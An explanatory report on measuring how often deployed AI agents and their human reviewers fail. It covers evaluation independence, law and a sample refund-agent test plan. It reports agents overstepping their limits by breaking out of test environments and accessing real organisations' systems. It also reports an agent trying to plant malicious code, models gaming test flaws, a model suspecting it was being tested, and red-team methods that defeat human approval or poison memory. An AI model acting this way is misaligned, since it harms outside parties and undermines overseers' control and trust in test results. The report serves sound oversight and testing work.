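A company that wants to replace the published rates with its own has to test the agent as installed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is software that turns the model's output into actions and may pause for approval. The scaffold connects the model to tools, memory and other services. A developer can test the model, but each company decides which tools to connect, what data the agent can read and who reviews its actions.

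Individual users then change the installation further. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written their own rules allowing shell commands, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A tester with a fresh installation would therefore test a set-up that about half of these users no longer had. To avoid this, the company can test the agent with settings copied from a random sample of its users' machines.

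### Testing in production or on a copy

An attack that succeeds in production does real damage, such as deleting customers' records. Testing a copy of the deployment is safer, but the copy lacks the real data and reviewers. Summer Yue's toy inbox, for example, was too small to trigger the failure that later occurred in her real one.

The best available remedy is to test the agent and its reviewers separately. Testers first attack the agent in a copy of the production system that matches it in size and software but contains invented customers. They then insert the bad actions the agent proposed there into the real approval queue, where the software discards each one after the reviewer has answered. This approach can still miss failures that depend on quirks of the real data.

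A copy is only safe if nothing in it can reach the outside world. In 2026 several organisations discovered that their test environments could.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test environment came from Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. By 30 July Anthropic had reached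 two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Irregular's tests also affected other developers. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a security flaw in an outside service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). NPR (2026) attributed the incident to human error and reported that Meta would not give further details of what the model did. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during Irregular's tests in May. Google said that Gemini stopped each time it identified the companies as real, and that Google had not announced the incidents because its safety measures had worked (Financial Express, *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*).

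In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces the publicly disclosed incidents to a single test scenario. Irregular's staff had invented a company name that happened to match a real internet domain, and the test environment had internet access. This explanation may be incomplete, because Anthropic says each of its three incidents arose in a different scenario. Either way, several developers relied on one supplier, so its mistakes could affect all of them at once.

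Irregular says the problem occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a rehearsal of 300 runs would have missed it at least 97% of the time. Checking directly whether the machines can reach the internet takes minutes and doesn't depend on an agent happening to find the opening.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access and, as usual in its cyber tests, switched off the developers' classifiers. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. Its general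 security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

Ten runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use. The set-up was permissive, and some task prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that another agent had left behind.

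The first investigation of such an accident can also be wrong. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its original search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic also partly withdrew its July explanation, which described the incidents as closer to operational failures in which the models reasonably mistook real systems for part of the exercise. It now thinks the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue.

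METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. Given Anthropic's experience, an initial scan is only moderately reassuring.

### What testers changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They also confirm that the agent can solve the task by permitted means. The prompt has to specify what the agent may and may not do. For example, it should include an instruction not to access the internet, not just a claim that there is no access. A live monitor ends the run if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

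Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A company's own monitor should therefore be able to stop a run based on commands and network traffic alone.

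AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding live monitoring. Irregular disabled the affected test and expanded its manual reviews. It says testers need to recheck invented names before each run, because people keep registering new domains. Google says its testing partner has changed its processes. In the United States, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

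Tighter isolation can make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. An agent may also behave differently in an isolated copy of the deployment. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took those actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

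### Getting permission from outside services

A company can authorise an attack on its own agent, but not on the email host, payment provider or cloud platform that the agent uses. AISI's agents had been active on the code-hosting site GitHub, which confirmed that some of their actions violated its terms of service. AISI had to help remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. Such incidents may also have legal consequences. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of a security company, argues in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that prosecutors must investigate if the victim of an AI agent's attack files a criminal complaint.

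The company should ask each provider for written permission that specifies the accounts, dates and kinds of test. If a provider refuses, testers can replace its service with a stand-in that returns realistic responses. A stand-in will usually lack the provider's safeguards, such as fraud checks on payments, so the test may overstate how much damage a bad action would do.

### Confidential data

The most realistic test cases come from real work, which is full of information about customers and staff. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions in manual and auto mode included only users who had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis, and they may use agents differently from other users. Confidentiality also limits what testers can publish. In July Anthropic withheld most transcripts of its three incidents to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders had to rely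 on its account of what the models had believed. Anthropic later revised that account.

One remedy is to replace personal details with invented ones before testers see the records, though this can remove the details that made a case difficult. Another is to give testers access under a contract. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers have since received the same kind of access to internal systems as employees. A company should also agree with testers in advance on what they may publish, because it will be tempted to restrict publication after seeing a bad result.

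### Versions that change within weeks

The Trajectory Labs results for Codex were out of date within three weeks, because OpenAI updated Auto-review before Anthropic published them. The company using an agent also changes it, for instance by connecting another tool or editing its standing instructions.

Testers should record the version and settings with every result, and rerun a fixed set of cases after each change. The reruns will show whether an old failure has returned, but a small set can't detect a modest increase in a low failure rate. Some cases should also stay hidden from whoever maintains the agent, as Apollo Research's held-out attacks did.

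Faster testing helps, but it leaves less time to check the test. Irregular says an evaluation with thousands of simulations typically takes 48 to 72 hours. A company under less pressure to release can spend a few days confirming that its copy is sealed.

### Harm that builds up over many steps

*Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* summarises a year of attacks by Microsoft's AI red team on deployed agents. The testers defeated human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. Microsoft gives no rates, so its findings can't provide a miss rate for the formula. The testers were also deliberately looking for weaknesses.

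They also found that harm often built up over a series of steps, none of which clearly needed review. Detecting this requires software that analyses the whole session, which most of the systems lacked. Harm sometimes extended beyond one session, because an injected instruction that reached an agent's stored memory could affect its later work. A tester who resets the agent after every run would miss this. In many of the most damaging attacks, the testers first got the agent to reveal how its tools and checks worked, often just by asking.

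Microsoft concludes that tests of the model alone will not reveal these failures. Testers need to let the agent finish whole tasks, sometimes over several sessions, and judge the final state of the system as well as each action. Microsoft also recommends that the approval software split a combined action into its parts before asking a person about it, describe the action based on the commands rather than the agent's account of them, and require stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

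These longer tests take more resources per result, because a 200-step task that ends in harm counts as one failure. Its steps are too closely related to count as separate trials.

### Testing employees without warning

Reviewers who know when a test is coming will read more carefully than usual. Anthropic's research vendor could avoid this by hiding the test's purpose from people who had agreed to take part in a paid study. But a company's employees can't easily refuse to take part, and they may fear for their jobs if they approve a planted action.

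Asking each employee for consent does not fully solve the problem, because someone who depends on an employer for their income may not feel free to say no. Legal requirements vary by country, so a company should take legal advice before it plants anything. In Germany, for example, a works council, which represents the employees, has a say when a company introduces technical systems that monitor their behaviour or performance.

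A reasonable compromise is to announce the programme but keep the timing and the cases secret, much as airports do with planted threat images. The company tells reviewers that their queue will sometimes contain planted requests, agrees with their representatives on what it will record, and promises not to use the results in decisions about individuals. Reporting only team totals makes that promise easier to keep. Afterwards, the company tells reviewers which requests were planted.

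The announcement will probably make people somewhat more careful, so the measured miss rate may be too low. If the programme runs for several months, the company can check whether the rate rises as people get used to it.

### A test plan for a refund agent

Suppose an online furniture shop has an agent that answers 20,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order and pays refunds of up to $200 by itself. Larger refunds need approval from one of 12 employees, who together review 2,000 a month. The shop wants to know how many of the refunds it pays break its policy.

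The scope covers the agent, its access to order records, the $200 limit, the approval screen and the 12 reviewers. It excludes the payment provider, the email host and the accounts of real customers. A bad action is any refund that breaks the written policy, such as one for a sofa the customer never returned. Several small refunds on one order also count if they add up to more than the customer paid, even though each would look acceptable on its own.

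Testers run the agent in a copy of the shop's system, with the same model version, instructions and limits as in production. The copy has no internet access, and a stand-in for the payment provider records refunds without paying them. Testers check both safeguards before every batch of runs. They test the reviewers in their normal queue, where software discards each planted refund after the reviewers answer.

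To test the agent, testers draw 3,000 requests at random from recent months and replace the personal details. They run each request once, together with any earlier messages about the same order. If the agent made no bad refunds, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad refunds would be 0.1%, or 20 a month. The testers also write 150 scenarios in which a customer tries to manipulate the agent, and run each four times. If no attempt succeeded, the upper bound for new scenarios of the same kind would be 2%. The shop should report this result separately, because it doesn't know how often customers try to manipulate the agent.

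To test the reviewers, the testers prepare 100 bad refunds above $200, based on the agent's mistakes in the copy and on past disputes, and 100 legitimate refunds that resemble them. They spread these at random over three months, so there is about one planted bad refund for every 60 real requests. The margin of error on the miss rate will be at most nine or ten percentage points either way, or somewhat more if a few reviewers account for most of the misses. Each reviewer will see only about eight bad refunds, too few to judge anyone individually, which fits the promise to staff.

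Testers stop at once if a planted refund leads to a real payment, a real customer receives a message, or the copy connects to anything outside. Otherwise, they complete all the planned cases whatever the early results look like, because letting the results decide when to stop would bias the rate. Every run also has a time limit, and the agent can end a task that it cannot complete. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the model broke its target, tried eight times to leave the exercise and couldn't, and only then looked for other ways to finish. If the shop changes the agent partway through, testers report the results before and after the change separately.

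The report gives the dates, versions and settings, the definition of a bad refund, and the number of cases and failures in each part. It also lists what the test excluded and anything that went wrong during it. A version for outsiders leaves out customer details and the wording of successful attacks.

Suppose the agent makes six bad refunds in the 3,000 ordinary requests, four of them below the $200 limit, and the reviewers miss 30% of the planted ones. The shop should then expect about 27 bad refunds a month that nobody reviews, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 68. About 13 more would reach the reviewers, who would approve about four of them, so about 31 bad refunds would go through each month. Perfect reviewers would prevent only those four. Lowering the $200 limit would probably help more, although the reviewers would then have more requests to read and might miss a larger share of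 the bad ones.

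## What makes a test independent, and who relies on the result?

A furniture shop that tests its own AI refund agent wants an accurate failure rate, because it loses money on every bad refund. If it also has to show the rate to an insurer or a business partner, it has a reason to want the rate to be low. Anyone who relies on a test therefore needs to know how much the tested company influenced it.

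*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and the access to the model. The evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and keep testing over time. A test can meet only some of these conditions.

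### Where influence can enter

Payment is the most obvious way a tester can lose its independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard to show what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of them decline, and no payment depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a testing firm may still worry about losing the next contract. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common fund that developers would pay into. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum host the fund, but the Forum is an association of those same developers, so someone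 else would need to decide who gets the money.

The choice of tests can matter even more. Published miss rates for Anthropic's permission classifier range from 5.7% to 81%, depending on the test, and a developer could truthfully quote either figure.

Access includes what testers can see and who runs the computers. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. They studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling these resources were at best partly independent. This finding follows partly from their definition of independence, which requires that evaluators be able to continue without a supplier's approval.

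The measured rate also depends on who judges the outcomes. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first count suggested that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours (OpenAI, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, 2026).

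A developer that chooses which results to publish can mislead readers even if every test is sound. Suppose an agent takes a bad action in 3% of attempts. A test of 100 attempts would find no failures about 5% of the time. If the developer commissions ten such tests and publishes only the best, the published test will show no failures 39% of the time. Developers could prevent this by announcing every test before it starts, because readers would then notice a missing result.

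### Four arrangements compared

| | In-house | Commissioned by the developer | Uncommissioned academic | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developer | Usually the developer | Universities and grants | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the tests | Developer | Tester, within an agreed scope | Researchers | Institute |
| Access | Full | Set by contract | Usually the same as any customer | Agreed with the developer, sometimes deep |
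| Who judges outcomes | Developer | Usually the tester | Researchers | Institute |
| Who controls publication | Developer | Often needs the developer's approval | Researchers | Institute, within its agreement |

In-house teams can test a model before release, repeat the test after every change and use confidential logs. The Frontier Model Forum argues that these teams also know their systems best, and that outside assessments can complement their work but not replace it. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because commercial pressure overrode safety concerns while Boeing certified much of its own work.

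Commissioned testers can get access that the public lacks. OpenAI has given some testers models without the usual safeguards and let others read the models' step-by-step reasoning. In return, they sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it has released don't limit refusals to those grounds. One excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly released versions from the confidentiality rules. Anthropic doesn't say whether Trajectory Labs, whose evaluation it commissioned, could have published an unwelcome result itself.

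Academic researchers who work without a commission can ask questions that a developer would rather avoid, and publish the answers. The 81% miss rate came from such a study. These researchers usually have to test the product as customers receive it, which makes failures harder to explain but makes the results more useful to a company that wants to know how the product behaves.

Government institutes have no product to sell and can draw on classified expertise, such as knowledge of weapons. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit enough specialists and keep up with new models, and that a purely public system would concentrate too much power over AI oversight. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research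 and the AI Underwriting Company. Such organisations would gain from a larger private market.

A report that lists several countries' institutes may describe only one or two independent sets of runs. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. In the 2025 test of agents, Kenya's institute built tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran any models.

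### Do outsiders measure the wrong thing?

Developers often object that an outsider with a poor set-up will measure the set-up rather than the model. In support, OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Raising the limit on the text that models could process and generate from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. GPT-5.5 also did better on long tasks when the software around it condensed the earlier conversation to keep the relevant parts.

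The same problem affects measurements of bad actions. If an agent gives up after 20 steps in a low-budget test, the tester won't see what it would have done at step 200. Outsiders can also overestimate how often bad actions occur by leaving out safeguards that real users have.

Access to a model's reasoning can give testers a reason for caution that they would miss if they saw only its answers. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the comparison runs.

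These are good arguments for giving outsiders more access, but they do little to justify relying on the developer's own figures, because the developer is withholding that access. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that assessors receive only the minimum information they need. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that tests through a model's public programming interface can't detect some serious risks. It supports draft EU rules under which official evaluators could have access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access that the developer's employees have.

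To measure how often people approve bad actions, one of the quantities in the formula, testers need access to the approval queue of the company that uses the agent. Deep access to the model helps little with this, and the model's developer usually can't grant access to the queue.

Official guidance has also focused on other kinds of test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators advice from government institutes, mainly on measuring what models can do. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and refers readers to other documents for some of these. OpenAI likewise leaves open how outsiders should measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

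### Legal risks for testers without an invitation

A researcher who attacks a commercial agent without permission may be breaking the terms of service, even if the aim is to report the weakness. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading developers' terms prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also end the researcher's other projects that depend on the same account.

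Longpre and colleagues report, from discussions with others in the field, that researchers may test milder attacks to avoid trouble. Published failure rates would then be based on attacks less dangerous than those a criminal would try.

They propose that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows published rules for disclosing weaknesses, and not to suspend accounts for such research. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, a developer could let universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

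The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is less clear whether it covers researchers who study mistakes an AI system makes unprompted, such as an agent deleting the wrong branch.

Longpre and other researchers followed this up in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect those who report, and a way to pass each report to every affected developer. The last proposal makes sense for prompt injection, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. A workshop that Princeton CITP describes also called for legal protection and standard evaluation practices. The problem remained open in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues recommended legal protection only for testers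 who follow established practice, so that careless testers would still be liable for the damage they cause.

A flaw report usually describes one success and omits the failed attempts. If researchers also recorded how many attempts they made, others could estimate an attack success rate from the reports.

### What laws and promises require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. After a postponement in 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

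Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often the overseers fail. A provider could install a stop button and warn users about automation bias without planting a bad case to see whether the overseer catches it. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy figures for the system, but not for the person supervising it.

A separate code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers who sign it to document external evaluations in their reports, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code also requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test.

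Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring audits. Under SB 315, large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Carahsoft, a technology distributor, says in its summary of the law that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The developer still chooses the auditor, so the auditor may want to be hired again.

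The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These frameworks describe how a developer manages catastrophic risks. An auditor would presumably look for the rate at which human reviewers miss failures only if the developer's framework relied on human review and committed the developer to measuring that rate. California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors, which could help a buyer find an auditor but would not measure how often AI systems fail.

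The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Embedding should give evaluators better access. Those who see internal discussions may also learn about tests that the company never published, though their contract determines whether they can tell anyone.

Brundage and colleagues suggest other safeguards that could be written into both laws and contracts. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor.

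### What certifiers and insurers need

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. Its control on adversarial robustness, which LatticeFlow AI reproduces, calls for a testing programme "conducted by qualified third parties". The Cloud Security Alliance lists third-party testing, monitoring and human review among the standard's safety topics. Neither text includes a measure of how many bad actions the human reviewers miss. A company could truthfully say that it has human review whether its reviewers miss 10% of bad actions or 95%.

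AIUC, the company behind the standard, also insures agents. Its founders argue that this keeps them strict, since AIUC would lose money if a certified agent failed. This is reasonable as long as AIUC bears a substantial share of the losses itself and its premiums don't depend on certifying as many customers as possible.

Insurers need to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harm because they have too little data, and argue that audits could supply it. The furniture shop's test shows why the data would need to be precise. It implied 27 unreviewed bad refunds a month, with an interval from 7 to 68. At $100 each, the expected loss would be about $32,000 a year, but anything from $8,000 to $82,000 would be plausible.

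The reviewers' miss rate adds little to that estimate, because most of the shop's bad refunds never reach a reviewer. The miss rate would be essential for a policy that covered only refunds above $200. About 13 bad refunds a month reach the reviewers. The insurer would pay for one or two of them if the reviewers missed 10%, and for about 12 if they missed 95%.

An insurer also has to know which agents its customers share. If 500 insured companies use the same agent and an update makes it delete the wrong files, the claims will arrive together. The insurer can't predict that from the previous version's average failure rate.

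### What to report with a failure rate

OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators state what claim their test supports, which system they tested, how much time and computing they allowed, and how they checked that the result was valid. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds the context of use, such as whether the test represents a typical user or an attacker. The table lists what else should accompany a failure rate for an agent with oversight, and applies that list to the results Anthropic published in August 2026.

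| Detail | Why it matters | In Anthropic's article |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Other versions, tools or permissions may fail at different rates | Gives software versions and reasoning settings for the prompt-injection test |
| Test set | Easy cases lower the rate | Describes the kinds of attack but doesn't list the dangerous commands |
| Sample | Repeated cases are less informative than new ones | Gives scenarios and repeats for Trajectory Labs, but no sample size for Apollo Research |
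| Interval | A rate from few cases may be far off | No intervals |
| False blocks | A layer can lower its miss rate by blocking more | No false-block rate |
| Payment and publication | The developer may have influenced or selected the results | Says who commissioned the prompt-injection test, but not who controlled publication |
| Expiry | The system will change | No date, but a warning that a new version of OpenAI's Auto-review could change the results |

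A description of the tested configuration needs to include more than the product name. Trajectory Labs ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting and the Claude models at a setting called "high". A company that runs any of these models at a lower setting can't assume the published rate applies.

Audit findings should also expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues propose. For an agent, that could happen the day after the test. Testers who need to keep most of their test cases secret can publish a few examples and let a trusted outsider inspect the rest.

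For the furniture shop, a usable statement might read as follows:

*In a copy of our system, the agent made 6 bad refunds in 3,000 randomly chosen past requests (0.2%, 95% interval 0.07% to 0.44%). We tested deliberate manipulation separately. Our 12 reviewers approved 30 of 100 planted bad refunds (22% to 40%) and refused 5 of 100 legitimate lookalikes (2% to 11%). They knew that tests would take place but not when. We paid for the test, our own staff judged the outcomes, and we controlled publication. The attached record gives the dates, software versions, settings and exclusions. These figures expire after six months, or earlier if we change the model, its tools, the $200 limit or the approval screen.*
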